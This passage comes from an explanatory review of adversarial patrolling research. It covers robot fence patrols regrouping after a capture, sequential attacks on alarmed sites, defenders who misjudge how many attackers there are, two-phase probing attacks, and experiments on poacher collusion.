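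If the time of an attack is known, each robot tosses its own coin to decide whether to go forward or back. Two neighbours walking towards each other can cover the gap between them in eight time units, so at least one of them reaches any given segment of the gap in that time with probability at least 1/2.

If the period starts late enough, the robots can use two versions of the same tour around the fence, one about half a gap behind the other, and each robot picks one. During any attack, one of the versions would then bring a robot past the point under attack.

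In the last case, each robot goes back and forth on a stretch of four segments, so it crosses each of them at least once in any eight time units. The fence has 21 such stretches. Six robots, each assigned at random to a different stretch, guard any given stretch with probability 6/21, or 0.286.

These plans fail badly if the timing is wrong. Sless Lin and colleagues describe a plan with a regrouping time of 15, designed for an attack at the moment of the capture. It detects such an attack with probability 0.5, ten times the later value of 0.05. If the attack instead begins 12 time units after the capture, the lowest detection probability drops to 0, because three time units of regrouping remain.

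Sless Lin and colleagues regard 1/2 as the most that any plan can achieve. In the example, this is right for an attack at the moment of the capture. Only robot 1 can then reach the eighth segment towards the hole and the first segment on its other side. It can't reach both in time, so one of them is unprotected at least half the time. When the robots have longer to prepare, they can do a little better. If all six circle the fence in the same direction, 14 segments apart, and start after a shared random delay, a robot passes a given segment during a given attack with probability 8/14, or 0.57.

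### What the second attacker can see

Six robots can guarantee 1/2 for a long period but only 0.05 when they patrol normally, because the attackers can see different things in the two cases. The 0.05 is for an attacker who sees exactly where the robots are when he strikes. In the model with two attacks, the attackers know the robots' strategy and see their positions at the time of the first attack, but they choose both places and times before it begins. The second attacker therefore doesn't know which routes the robots have drawn since the first attack.

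Sless Lin and colleagues defend this assumption for cases where attackers must organise in advance, perhaps because the terrain is difficult or they have to stay out of sight. If the second attacker could watch the robots during the regrouping, he would see which six of the 21 stretches had a robot and go to one of the others, and the guarantee of 0.286 would fall to zero. The robots are easy to follow because they commit to a whole route as soon as one of them catches the first intruder. Sless Lin and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the robots keep randomising along the way.

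Under the assumption, the plan for the third phase is also more cautious than necessary. After regrouping, the robots return to the patrol with random turns, which Agmon and colleagues designed for an attacker who is watching. An attacker who had fixed his plan in advance would fail more than half the time against robots that simply circled the fence after a random delay. Random turns make sense if the second attacker may be able to see the robots again by then.

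### When the second attack can come at any time

If the defenders know nothing about the timing, they need a plan without a weak moment. Sless Lin and colleagues compute one as follows:

1. Choose a range of possible durations. For each duration, list every route that takes a robot from its present position to its new one in exactly that time.
2. Discard the routes that are never better than some other route.
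3. For each remaining route and each possible starting time of an attack, record which segments the route crosses before the attack ends.
4. Find the probabilities of the durations and routes that make the lowest detection probability, over all segments and starting times, as high as possible.
5. When a robot catches an intruder, draw one duration for the whole team. Each of the other robots then draws a route of that length.

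For a given duration, the detection probability has the same form as for alarm units that draw separately. The program averages this probability over the durations. The problem is again non-convex, so the solver may stop at a good plan that is not optimal.

The program has to consider all the durations together. Any plan with a single duration has a lowest detection probability of 0, so optimising each duration alone gives no reason to prefer one plan to another. A plan's value depends on whether it protects the segments that plans for other durations leave open at the same moment.

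A robot's behaviour can be described by listing whole routes, although their number grows exponentially with the duration. Most earlier work instead gave probabilities for the robot's next move, depending on its current position or its last few moves. Sless Lin and colleagues tried two formulations of this type, and neither produced results. One needed more than 50 million variables for just five robots, 30 segments and a regrouping time of at most 10. The other was smaller, but it contained so many products of probabilities that four different solvers failed on it. With whole routes, the computer can do most of the work beforehand, including checking that every robot arrives at the right place on time. The only products left come from robots that cover the same segment and from the mixture of durations.

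### Discarding routes

The second step makes the calculation possible by removing dominated routes. One route dominates another if, for every possible starting time of an attack, it crosses in time every segment that the other does. Moving all of a robot's probability from the dominated route to the better one never lowers the detection probability on any segment, whatever the other robots do, so the program can drop every dominated route without making the best plan worse.

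This works less well for fragments of routes, which is one reason the formulations with shorter memory failed. A fragment that looks better alone may be worse when combined with what the robot does before and after it. The program can therefore safely discard fewer fragments, and it has to consider each one at many different times and places.

In the worst case, the number of useful routes still grows exponentially with the duration. Sless Lin and colleagues prove this with two routes of equal duration, neither of which dominates the other. Both return the robot to its starting place and direction, so it can repeat and combine them in any order, and each additional route doubles the number of combinations.

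They tested how much the step saves in more than 11,000 settings, with 2 to 10 robots, 3 to 6 segments between robots and durations of up to 12. In one case with a duration of 12, 3,355 of 21,745 routes remained. The share that remained fell as the duration grew. It also fell quickly as attacks became longer, because a longer attack gives a robot more time to reach the segment and makes many routes equally good. Finding the useful routes took little time compared with the time it saved, since the solvers could not handle the full list.

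### How good the plans are

Sless Lin and colleagues tested the plans themselves on a much smaller scale, using ten combinations of 3 to 8 robots with 5 to 12 segments between neighbouring robots, on fences of up to 84 segments. They compared each plan with the detection probability of the regrouped team. No plan for a second attack at any time can beat this probability, because the second attacker can always wait until the team has regrouped.

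With only short durations to choose from, the lowest detection probability was 0, as expected from the theory. It jumped to more than 70% of the ceiling as soon as the range included durations long enough to cover each other's weak moments, and rose to between 88% and 98% with still longer ones. Sless Lin and colleagues prove that the improvement from adding longer durations eventually becomes negligible, so a program can stop adding them at some point without losing much.

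In these plans, the shortest regrouping is the most likely, even though the robots' moves are then completely predictable. It brings the robots to their best patrol sooner, and an occasional long regrouping is enough to stop the attacker from relying on a short one. Similarly, the best schedule on Lin's perimeter is mostly regular and randomises only some of the departures.

But even a high percentage of a low ceiling gives little protection. With six robots on 84 segments the ceiling is about 0.05, so an attacker who waits gets in about 19 times out of 20 however well the robots regroup. Good regrouping removes the moments when he would be certain to succeed, but most of the damage comes from losing a robot from a team that was already thinly spread. Getting the busy robot back quickly might matter more than how the others move in the meantime. Sless Lin and colleagues list the effect of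 the inspection time as a question for later work.

### Two attacks at once

The attackers do not have to wait for each other. Sless Lin and colleagues show that two simultaneous attacks can guarantee at least one success, because the robots turn together to stay equally spaced.

In the example with seven robots, robot A stands at one end of a 12-segment gap, facing it, and robot B at the other end with its back to it. Two attackers strike segments 5 and 9, counted from A. Within eight time units, only A can reach segment 5, and only if the team goes forward, while only B can reach segment 9, and only if the team turns back. The team doesn't have time to do both, so at least one attacker gets in.

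Sless Lin and colleagues nevertheless leave this case out, because they assume that the attackers would not accept a plan in which one of them is always captured so that the other succeeds. In the example, though, neither attacker is certain to be captured. With the best *p* for this spacing, about 0.8, the robots catch the attacker at segment 5 39% of the time and the one at segment 9 15% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, both get in. An attacker who would take part in two successive attacks, where the first to go in faces a 15% risk at the weakest segment, might well accept a higher risk to guarantee that at least one of them gets in.

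The robots have the same weakness as the two guards who tossed a single coin in the previous section. If A and B turned independently, they would sometimes catch both attackers, about 6% of the time at these two segments. They would also drift apart, leaving other segments less protected against a single attacker. Sless Lin and colleagues don't work out how a team should balance these two dangers.

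### More attackers, and attackers who know less

Sless Lin and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend their method to more than two attackers. In the example, if two robots are busy with intruders, the other five are on average 16.8 segments apart, which is too far to protect every segment against an attack shorter than about nine time units. A third attacker needs only eight, so if he can see the robots, he is certain to get in unless one of the busy robots returns in time.

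*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025) studies a different setting, in which longer series of intruders approach a target one after another and vehicles can't turn sharply. It reduces the contest to a two-state Markov chain, which gives a formula for the percentage of intruders captured in both finite and endless series.

The defenders can also try to limit what the attackers know. The outcome of an attack depends on the spacing between robots, which the attackers work out from how many there are. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017) studies ways to make a team seem larger than it is. The defenders can add dummy robots that look real but can't detect anything. If an attacker sees only part of the fence, the robots can also move closer together there and speed up outside his view to get into position.

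If the robots never turn and all move at the same speed, this second trick eventually fails, because a robot that leaves the visible part takes too long to come round again and the attacker finds one missing where it was expected. Robots that turn at random don't have to appear on a fixed schedule, so they can keep up the illusion without moving any faster. But the method in the paper can never make the team look twice as large as it is.

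## One patroller facing several attackers at alarmed sites

On the fence, a first intruder weakens the patrol by keeping one robot busy. When a single patroller protects a whole map, a first attack can weaken her defense by making her travel. If she answers an alarm at one end of a town, an accomplice can attack the other end while she is too far away to return in time, but if she ignores the alarm, she loses the first site.

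De Nittis and Gatti study this problem in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*. Their motivating case is the night of 13 November 2015 in Paris, when terrorists struck six places across the city. They model the three that were closest together: the corner of Rue Bichat and Rue Alibert, Rue de la Fontaine-au-Roi, and the Bataclan theatre. The model places these sites, which are at most about 1,150 metres apart, on a small graph with one patrol. The attack duration at each site reflects how easily the attackers could hide and escape afterwards.

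### The rules

The map, site values and attack durations work as in the earlier alarm games. The alarm never fails, never sounds without cause and always identifies the exact site. The patroller faces *k* attackers, who follow a single plan and can always see the patroller. At first, the defender knows *k*.

The patroller begins by choosing a post. In each turn, the attackers first wait or strike one or more sites, and then the patroller stays where she is or takes one step. An attacker remains at his site until his attack ends or she arrives. If she arrives in time, he is out of the game and she can move on at once, unlike the robots that have to stay with an intruder. Another attacker may then strike the same site. If she arrives too late, the defender loses the value of the site and the attackers gain it.

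In this game, the two sides take turns and both see everything that happens, as in chess. Each side therefore has a best move in every position and doesn't need to choose at random, unlike in most of the earlier games. With only one attacker, the patroller's best plan is to wait at a well-chosen post and take the shortest path to the alarm.

### A diversion

A small example shows the value of attacking in sequence. Sites A and B are four steps apart on a line, each attack takes four turns, and there are two attackers.

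If the attackers have to strike at the same moment, the patroller can save both sites. She waits at A, catches the attacker there immediately and walks to B, arriving on the fourth turn, just in time.

If the attackers can strike one after the other, one of them starts at B. The patroller has no time to spare and must set off at once. As soon as she has taken one step, the second attacker strikes A. She is now one step from A and three from B, and she can't save both:

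| Her choice | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to B, then return to A | She arrives 7 turns after the strike and loses it | She arrives on turn 4 and saves it |
| Return to A, then go to B | She arrives 1 turn after the strike and saves it | She arrives on turn 6 and loses it |

Stationing the patroller between the two sites doesn't help. She needs at least five turns to visit both from there, so the attackers can take one by striking both at the same time.

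On this map, attacks would have to last at least six turns for her to save both sites regardless of timing. She would then have time to turn back if the second strike came after her first step, or to visit B first if it came later. Being able to wait therefore helps the attackers as much as finishing the attack at each site two turns sooner.

### When the shortest path is the wrong one

The patroller's route to the first alarm also matters. In another example by De Nittis and Gatti, an attack takes five turns at site 1 and three turns at site 2. The patroller is at S when the alarm sounds at site 1. She can reach site 1 in three steps through *a* and *b*, or in four steps through *c*, *d* and *e*. Site 2 is one step from both *d* and *e*.

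The table shows what she can still do if the second attacker strikes site 2 at each moment:

| Turn | Short route | If site 2's alarm sounds now | Long route | If site 2's alarm sounds now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | Site 2 within 3 turns, site 1 on turn 5 | S | Site 2 within 3 turns, site 1 on turn 5 |
| 1 | *a* | Site 2 is 4 steps away, so she loses a site | *c* | Site 2 within 2 turns, site 1 on turn 5 |
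| 2 | *b* | Site 1 on turn 3, site 2 within 3 turns | *d* | Site 2 within 1 turn, site 1 on turn 5 |
| 3 | Site 1 | Site 2 within 2 turns | *e* | Site 1 on turn 4, site 2 within 3 turns |
| 4 | | | Site 1 | Site 2 within 2 turns |

The short route has one weak point, at *a*, and attackers who are watching will wait until the patroller gets there. The long route has no such point, because it uses one of the two turns she has to spare at the start to keep her close to site 2. The fastest regrouping on the fence has a weakness similar to the short route's.

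The patroller faces this dilemma only because she starts at S. If she started at *e*, she would be one step from both sites and could save both, no matter when the attackers struck. The defender therefore has to judge each post by the best routes that start from it.

### Many strikes at the same moment

De Nittis and Gatti work out the case in which all *k* attackers strike at once before turning to sequential attacks. Using an attacker carries no penalty, so all of them strike, each at a different site. The patroller then needs a route that reaches all of these sites in time, which is the covering route of the earlier alarm games.

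Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard when *k* can be any number, even on trees. The proof uses the vague alarms of Basilico and colleagues, which report one attack somewhere in a set of sites. To be certain of stopping that attack, a patroller needs a route that reaches every site in the set in time. She needs the same route if attackers strike all of those sites at once and each site has its own alarm. A fast method for simultaneous attacks would therefore also solve the vague-alarm problem, which is hard even on trees.

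The problem is much easier with few attackers. The patroller can visit three attacked sites in only six possible orders. For larger numbers, an algorithm from the earlier work avoids listing every order, and its running time grows as 2ᵏ × *k*⁵. The defender has to solve this problem for each post and each set of sites the attackers could choose. With three attackers on a map of 50 places, all of them sites, there are 19,600 possible sets and 980,000 combinations of set and post, each quick to solve.

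### Finding the best response to two attackers

Strikes in sequence seem much harder to plan for, because the attackers can wait as long as they like and the number of possible games is infinite. For a fixed number of attackers, De Nittis and Gatti nevertheless find the best play in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the map. They do this by dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones. For two attackers the program works like this:

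1. Fix the patroller's post and the site of the first strike.
2. Draw up a table with a row for every place on the map and a column for every turn. Each cell will hold a route that brings the patroller to that place on that turn, along with a score. The score is the worst result she could suffer if the second strike came at any point on the route so far.
3. For each cell that holds a route, suppose that the second strike comes now. Subtract the turns already used from the time left at the first site. For every other site, find her best way of responding to both attacks, and note the site where the result is worst for her.
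4. If this result is worse than the cell's score, replace the score with it.
5. Extend the route to each neighbouring place in the next column. If two routes arrive in the same cell, keep the one with the better score.
6. When the table is complete, compare the best route to the first site with the option of staying at the post, and keep the better one.
7. Repeat all this for every first site and every post, and station the patroller where her worst case is least bad.

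(In step 5, the printed pseudocode keeps the route with the lower score, which contradicts the proof.)

In the example with the two routes, the program fills the cells for *a* and *c* on turn 1. The route through *a* has a score of one lost site, which remains until the end. The route through *c* reaches site 1 a turn later with no loss, so the program chooses it.

The table can be finite for two reasons. First, the attackers gain nothing by delaying the second strike until the patroller is on her way back, because she is then free to go anywhere, whereas at the same place on the way out she still had to save the first site. Second, the patroller gains nothing by passing through the same place twice, because cutting out the loop gets her to the remaining places sooner. Her route therefore has no more steps than the map has places.

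Step 5 can safely discard the worse of two routes because both leave the patroller in the same place at the same time, with the same choices ahead. The routes differ only in what could have happened before that point.

For a map of *n* places, the table has *n*² cells, and each cell requires checking up to *n* second strikes. There are up to *n*² combinations of a post and a first site, so the total work grows as *n*⁵. For 100 places, the program takes about ten billion steps, which a computer can manage. If the attackers don't make their best move, the defender can run the program again from the current position.

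De Nittis and Gatti decide against restricting the patroller to strategies in which her move depends only on where she is or on a limited memory of the past. This restriction would make the game a standard stochastic game, but the best restricted strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy overall.

### More than two attackers

With more attackers, the program has to track which sites are under attack and which attackers the patroller has already caught. If all but one of the attackers strike first, a third dimension in the table records the sites under attack, and the rest of the method stays much the same.

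If more attackers are still waiting, the program has to consider every way the next one could strike, and the one after that. It breaks the game into smaller problems, first solving those where a single attacker remains and then working backwards. For a map with 50 sites and a first strike by a single attacker, De Nittis and Gatti's formula gives 1,225 smaller problems with three attackers and about 5.5 trillion with five. The method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of attackers, but the exponent grows with the square of that number.

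The 2018 paper has no experiments. La Malfa (2017) evaluates the exact algorithm experimentally in *Proteggere obiettivi sensibili in un contesto di attacchi sequenziali*, a master's thesis on the same game.

### When the defender miscounts the attackers

All these calculations assume that the defender knows how many attackers there are, which she rarely would. The usual remedy is to assign a probability to each possible number. De Nittis and Gatti reject this because the game would need a separate branch for each number and both sides would have to agree on the probabilities. Instead they ask how much a defender can lose if she plays her best strategy for a guessed number and the guess is wrong.

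They first measure this with a ratio. They rescale the defender's result so that it is 1 if she loses nothing and 0 if she loses the *k* most valuable sites, then divide it by what she would have achieved with the right number. A ratio of 1 means that the mistake did not worsen her result.

The ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0 even if the patroller is wrong about the number of attackers by only one. Suppose there are two attackers but she expects one. One step from her post is a site worth 1, where an attack takes one turn. Two steps away in the other direction is a site worth 0.01, where an attack takes two turns. The first attacker strikes the site worth 0.01. She expects no other attacker, so she leaves her post to save it, and the second attacker takes the site worth 1.

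Overestimating the number of attackers can be just as bad. Suppose the patroller expects two attackers but there is only one. Two sites, worth 1 and 0.99, are each one step from her post, and attacks take one turn. The attacker strikes the site worth 0.99. She stays at her post because, if she responded, a second attacker could take the site worth 1. There is no second attacker, so she loses 0.99 unnecessarily.

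| | Loss with the right number | Loss with the wrong number | Ratio of results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attackers, she expects one | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| One attacker, she expects two | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The ratio approaches 0 as the low-value site loses value or as the two nearly equal sites get closer in value. De Nittis and Gatti prove that the worst-case ratio is 0 for every wrong guess, whether it is off by one or by ten. They use the difference instead because the ratio can't help the defender choose a guess.

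The worst extra loss from misjudging the number of attackers, measured as a difference, depends on the size of the error. If there are *k* attackers and the defender guesses too low, this loss approaches *k* minus the guess, in units of the most valuable site's value. If the guess is too high, it approaches the guess minus *k*, up to a maximum of *k*. Against two attackers, a defender who expects three therefore loses at most the value of one top site more than with a correct guess, and a defender who expects four or ten loses at most twice that value.

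A defender who misjudges the number of attackers loses at most one extra site for each attacker she is off by. If she expects too few, she can ignore the surplus strikes, each of which takes at most one site. If she expects too many, her plan works at least as well against the actual number as against the number she expected, and each attacker she added to her guess raises the loss she plans for by at most one site.

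According to the paper's abstract, the loss grows with the error. This holds for underestimates, but for overestimates it holds only until the guess reaches twice the true number, because *k* attackers can't take more than *k* sites. The example meant to show that the worst loss can occur between the true number and twice that number is also flawed. It places sites *k* steps from the post, where attacks last fewer than *k* turns, so the patroller could never save them from the post. The case of a guess that is one too high is sound, since the table above shows such a loss.

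### Deciding alarm by alarm

Instead of guessing, a defender may prefer to respond to each alarm with a fixed rule. Computer scientists call such a rule an online algorithm because it handles each event without information about later ones. Its competitive factor is the worst-case value of the same ratio as before, and the rule is competitive if this factor is above 0.

De Nittis and Gatti show the difficulty with a map that has one far site and *k* − 1 near ones, all worth 1. The patroller can reach every near site in time if she stays close to her post. The first alarm sounds at the far site, which is so distant that she must leave at once to save it, and then she can't return in time to save any other.

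If there is only one attacker, the patroller should go. Staying saves nothing, so a rule that makes her stay has a factor of 0. If there are *k* attackers, she should stay and save the *k* − 1 near sites. Going saves only one site, so a rule that makes her go has a factor of 1/(*k* − 1). A rule without random choices has to do one or the other, so it cannot guarantee a factor above 1/(*k* − 1).

According to the paper's abstract, however, no competitive deterministic algorithm exists. The two statements agree if the number of attackers is unlimited, since 1/(*k* − 1) falls towards 0 as *k* grows. If the defender knows there are at most five attackers, the theorem rules out only guarantees above 1/4.

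The paper also describes this bound as tight, but the proof does not show that any rule achieves it, and for two attackers no rule does. The formula gives 1 in that case, which would mean that the patroller does just as well without knowing whether there is a second attacker. But suppose the near site is worth 1 and the far site 1/2. If the patroller goes to the far site and a second attacker takes the near one, she saves 1/2 when she could have saved 1. If she stays and there is no second attacker, she loses 1/2 when she could have lost nothing. Her factor is 1/2 in both cases.

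Random choices help here because the defender no longer knows how many attackers there are. De Nittis and Gatti suggest that she toss a coin whenever an alarm would draw her away, and go only if it lands heads. If three attackers target one far site and two near ones, she saves one site half the time and two the other half, for an average of 1.5. She would save 2 if she knew the number of attackers, so her factor is 0.75. If she always went to the far site, her factor would be 0.5.

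The patroller does even better on this map with a biased coin. If she goes with probability 2/3, she gets a factor of 2/3 whether there is one attacker or three. With a fair coin, she gets only 1/2 against a single attacker.

The attackers can respond with more decoys. If the map has several far sites, they can strike these one at a time until the coin sends her away. De Nittis and Gatti calculate the coin's factor for the number of decoys that hurts her most:

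| Number of attackers | Upper limit for any rule without a coin | Fair coin, worst number of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(The paper gives slightly higher figures for the coin, such as 0.87 for three attackers, because one of its sums has a term too many.)

The abstract describes the randomised rule as twice as good as any deterministic one. On these maps that is about right for four to ten attackers, but the advantage disappears as their number grows. The calculation covers only this family of maps, so it doesn't guarantee the same factor elsewhere. De Nittis and Gatti present it as a first step and leave to later work the question of how well random rules can do in general.

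They also leave out faulty alarms, although attackers who can spare one of their team can already create something like a false alarm by striking a site they don't care about.

### Reassigning guards between strikes

Other researchers have studied successive attacks in security games, where guards usually don't have to walk along a graph. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (*Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games*, 2019) let the defender commit to a strategy that reassigns her guards after each attack, based on what both sides have observed. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so they look for a compact way to describe them. They also run experiments to measure what each side gains or loses when attacks come in sequence.

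Their algorithm could handle at most two attacks. Tomášek, Bošanský and Nguyen (2020), in *Using One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games for Solving Zero-Sum Security Games*, extended the approach to longer sequences of attacks when one side's gain is the other's loss. They treat the contest as a game in which one player knows the full situation and the other has to infer part of it. This uncertainty can be described compactly, so they can use an existing search method. One version of their algorithm is exact. The other simplifies how the defender can move her guards, and it usually finds good strategies on problems too large for the exact version. They note that the cost of moving a guard could represent the distance between sites on a graph, which would bring their game closer to a patrol.

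The number of possible defender plans also grows exponentially with the number of attacks. In a University of Oregon thesis, *Double-Oracle Deep Reinforcement Learning for Handling Exponential Action Space*, Tan (2022) handles this by combining machine learning with two-sided row generation, also called the double-oracle method.

### A first strike that reveals or misleads

In De Nittis and Gatti's game, the attackers see the patroller from the start and use the first strike to make her move. Attackers who can't see the patrols can use a first strike to locate them. Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak's *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games* (2023) uses the border between Belarus and Ukraine as its example, citing a Ukrainian report that Belarusian guards sent groups of migrants there to find places with little protection.

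In a small version of the game, two patrols guard four sections of a border. A large group of smugglers gains 50, 100, 150 or 200 by crossing section 1, 2, 3 or 4, and loses the same amount if a patrol is there. A small group's gains and losses are a fifth as large. The defender expects a small group 80% of the time and a large one 20% of the time, never both. Her best plan is to guard either sections 1 and 3 or sections 2 and 4, with equal probability.

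Under this plan, two groups that work together can always get the large one across. The small group tries section 1. If it meets a patrol, the other patrol must be at section 3, so the large group crosses at section 4 and gains 200. If it doesn't, the patrols must be at sections 2 and 4, so the large group crosses at section 3 and gains 150. The small group's wins and losses cancel out on average, so the average total gain is 175. Two attackers who strike at the same moment can exploit this kind of coin toss in a similar way, but they know only the pattern, whereas the smugglers also learn how the coin landed.

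Nagórko and colleagues compute plans that allow for some chance of a two-phase attack. These plans use all six pairs of sections, so a single probe reveals much less. The table shows the defender's average payoff:

| Chance of a two-phase attack that the plan assumes | Payoff if groups act alone | Payoff if groups work together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | −175 |
| 17% | −0.8 | −24.9 |
| 50% | −2.4 | −20.3 |
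| 100% | −7.9 | −16.2 |

A defender who assigns even a 17% probability to the groups being coordinated avoids most of the loss, and she loses very little if they turn out to act alone. Here a rough guess about the attackers is almost as good as an exact one, unlike in De Nittis and Gatti's examples, where a defender who is wrong by one about the number of attackers can lose nearly everything. The border patrols have no alarm to answer and stay in place for the whole period, so the defender only has to avoid a pattern that reveals too much and doesn't have to decide whether to abandon one site for another.

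A first strike can also influence what the defender believes about future attacks. In *Sequential Manipulative Attacks in Security Games*, Nguyen and Sinha (2021) consider a defender who predicts the attacker's behaviour from past attacks and adjusts her patrols accordingly. The attacker knows this and chooses his targets over many rounds to mislead her. Earlier work on such deception assumed that the defender learns and responds only once.

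## Attackers who choose whether to collude

In the last three sections the attackers act as one player, and one of them may take a bigger risk so that another gets through. Poachers and smugglers who work for themselves need a reason to help each other, and any of them can refuse. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of profitable partnerships. Groups of poachers share the costs of storing and transporting their goods. Drug traders work with terrorist organisations to get shipments through certain areas. In the United States, payday lenders have partnered with Native American tribes, which are exempt from state regulation. A defender can try to make such a partnership unprofitable for one of the partners.

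### Equal shares and a bonus

Gholami (2019), in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, sets out the model in full. Two attackers have separate sets of sites, and the defender has some number of guards, who can stand at any site. The attackers observe the coverage of every site, and each then chooses a site to attack and decides whether to collude. If both agree, each successful attack earns a bonus ε on top of the site's value, and they split their total payoff equally. The bonus represents any gain from working together, such as a cheaper route to the buyers. In the zero-sum version, the defender's loss includes the bonus.

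Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the most each attacker can expect to gain alone, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the most each can expect to bring in with the bonus. Attacker 1 wants to collude if

(*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2 > *a*₁,

and attacker 2 if the same half share exceeds *a*₂. One refusal is enough to prevent collusion. Two refusals always form an equilibrium, because an offer that the other turns down achieves nothing. Gholami therefore assumes that the attackers collude whenever both strictly gain from it, and that they settle ties in the defender's favour.

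The equal split lets the defender discourage collusion. When the attackers pool their gains, the one who would do better alone loses half the difference between *a*₁ and *a*₂ and gets half of the bonuses, which is at most ε. He therefore has no reason to join once the difference reaches 2ε. The defender can create this difference by guarding one attacker's sites less than the other's. A smaller difference is often enough, because failed attacks earn no bonus. If all sites are about equally valuable, Gholami estimates that 2ε(1 − *m*/*n*) is enough for *m* guards and *n* sites.

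### Two poachers and four sites

Suppose one ranger protects a park with a northern and a southern half. Each half has a rich site worth 4 and a poor site worth 2, and one poacher works in each half. A poacher who meets the ranger gains nothing, and the bonus is 1.

If the poachers could not collude, the ranger would do best to divide her time equally between the two rich sites. Each poacher would then gain 2 on average, whichever of his sites he chose. But if they can collude, each strikes his unguarded poor site, which is now worth 3, and the ranger loses 6. She has two ways to improve on this. She can accept the partnership and spread her time so that it earns as little as possible, or she can break it up:

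| | Even plan | Plan that accepts collusion | Plan that breaks it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the north, rich / poor | 0.50 / 0 | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0 |
| Coverage in the south, rich / poor | 0.50 / 0 | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| North poacher's gain alone | 2 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| South poacher's gain alone | 2 | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| Each poacher's share if they collude | 3 | 2.81 | 3.20 |
| Do they collude? | Yes | Yes | No |
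| Ranger's loss | 6 | 5.63 | 4.80 |

Under the third plan, the north poacher gets 3.20 whether or not he colludes, so he doesn't, and the south poacher has nobody to collude with. The ranger loses 4.80, the least she can lose in this game.

She would lose only 4 if the poachers had no way to collude, so preventing collusion adds 0.80 to her loss. Moving 0.3 of her time from the northern rich site to the south raises the north poacher's gain by 1.20. It lowers the south poacher's gain by only 0.40, because he can switch to his poor site and she has to guard both.

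The plan also depends on knowing the bonus precisely. If it is 1.1 instead of 1, a share in the partnership is worth 3.28, the north poacher joins, and the ranger loses 6.56. She can allow for this by planning for a bonus of 1.2, which means covering the northern rich site with probability 0.14, the southern rich site with 0.62 and the southern poor site with 0.24. Her loss rises from 4.80 to 4.97, and the poachers don't collude for any bonus up to 1.2. An error in her estimate of what the sites are worth to the poachers can also lead them to collude, and a margin helps there too.

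For larger games, Gholami finds the best plan with SPECTRE-R, a mixed-integer program whose yes-or-no variables record who attacks which site and who agrees to collude. If the program listed every possible group of colluders, the number of constraints would grow exponentially with the number of attackers, but in a more careful version it grows only with the cube of that number.

### How people decided

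Gholami tested the theory on 700 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant played a poacher in an African national park divided into two halves of nine sites each. The sites had different numbers of hippos, and a heat map showed how likely an attack was to succeed at each one. A successful attack scored the number of hippos at the site, and a failed one scored −1. Participants first said whether they wanted to collude with the poacher in the other half, and then chose a site. Colluders got a bonus of 1 per successful attack and split their rewards equally. Participants earned 50 cents plus between 4 cents and $1.32, depending on their results.

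The other poacher was a computer program, though the instructions suggested a human. It followed the rational rule, asking to collude when its half had more rangers and refusing when its half had fewer. One map had three rangers and the other had four, and the two halves of each map were identical apart from the rangers. On each map Gholami tried four ranger plans, in which the difference between what the two poachers could gain alone was 0, 1, 2 or 3. About 50 new participants played against each plan.

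Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) calculated in *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* that rational poachers would abruptly stop colluding at a difference of 0.9 on one map and 0.8 on the other. The rangers would do best at a difference of 1.5.

Participants in the less guarded half became gradually less willing to collude as the difference grew. Some refused when the difference was small and colluding would have paid. A considerable number still agreed when the difference was large, although nobody can gain by giving up half of a difference of 3 for a bonus of 1. Participants in the more heavily guarded half wanted to collude at every difference, as the theory predicts.

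Gholami and colleagues point to research on fairness as one explanation. Inequity aversion theory holds that people dislike unequal outcomes even when they benefit from them. Attitudes to groups also seem to matter. After the game, participants answered eight survey questions about whether they put themselves or their group first. Those who leaned towards the group were more willing to collude in nearly every setting, whichever half they played in.

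The experiment measured willingness to collude more than collusion itself. Participants couldn't talk to, bargain with or get to know their supposed partner. Participants in the more heavily guarded half never got a partner, because the program always refused them. In analysing which sites people attacked, Gholami assumed that the choice depended on a participant's own wish to collude and not on the partner's answer. The stakes were also tiny compared with those of actual poaching.

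### A defence fitted to the players

Gholami then replaced the rational poachers with a statistical model fitted to the players' choices. Like the attackers in Mutzari and colleagues' 2022 model, these poachers favour better sites but choose partly at random. They judge a site by its reward, its penalty and their impression of its coverage. The fitted curves show that players underrated low chances of meeting a ranger and overrated high ones, the reverse of what psychologists usually find. A poacher is more likely to offer to collude when collusion looks better on average across the sites.

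The model sets the chance of collusion equal to the lower of the two poachers' chances of offering it. If the poachers decide independently, the actual chance is only slightly lower, because the disadvantaged one nearly always offers.

A second program, SPECTRE-BR, finds the ranger plan with the lowest expected loss under this model. Its plan had a lower average loss than all four rational plans on both maps. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions were on the second map, against the plans with differences of 2 and 3.

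The results also suggest that preventing more collusion is not always better for the rangers. On the second map they lost less at a difference of 2 than at a difference of 3, even though more participants colluded at 2. A larger difference deters a few more people from colluding, but everyone else in the less guarded half finds easier targets.

In the park example, if the north poacher joins the partnership against his incentives, the ranger loses 6.40 under the plan meant to break it up, compared with 5.63 if she accepts it from the start. Accepting the partnership is better for her if he joins more than about 52% of the time.

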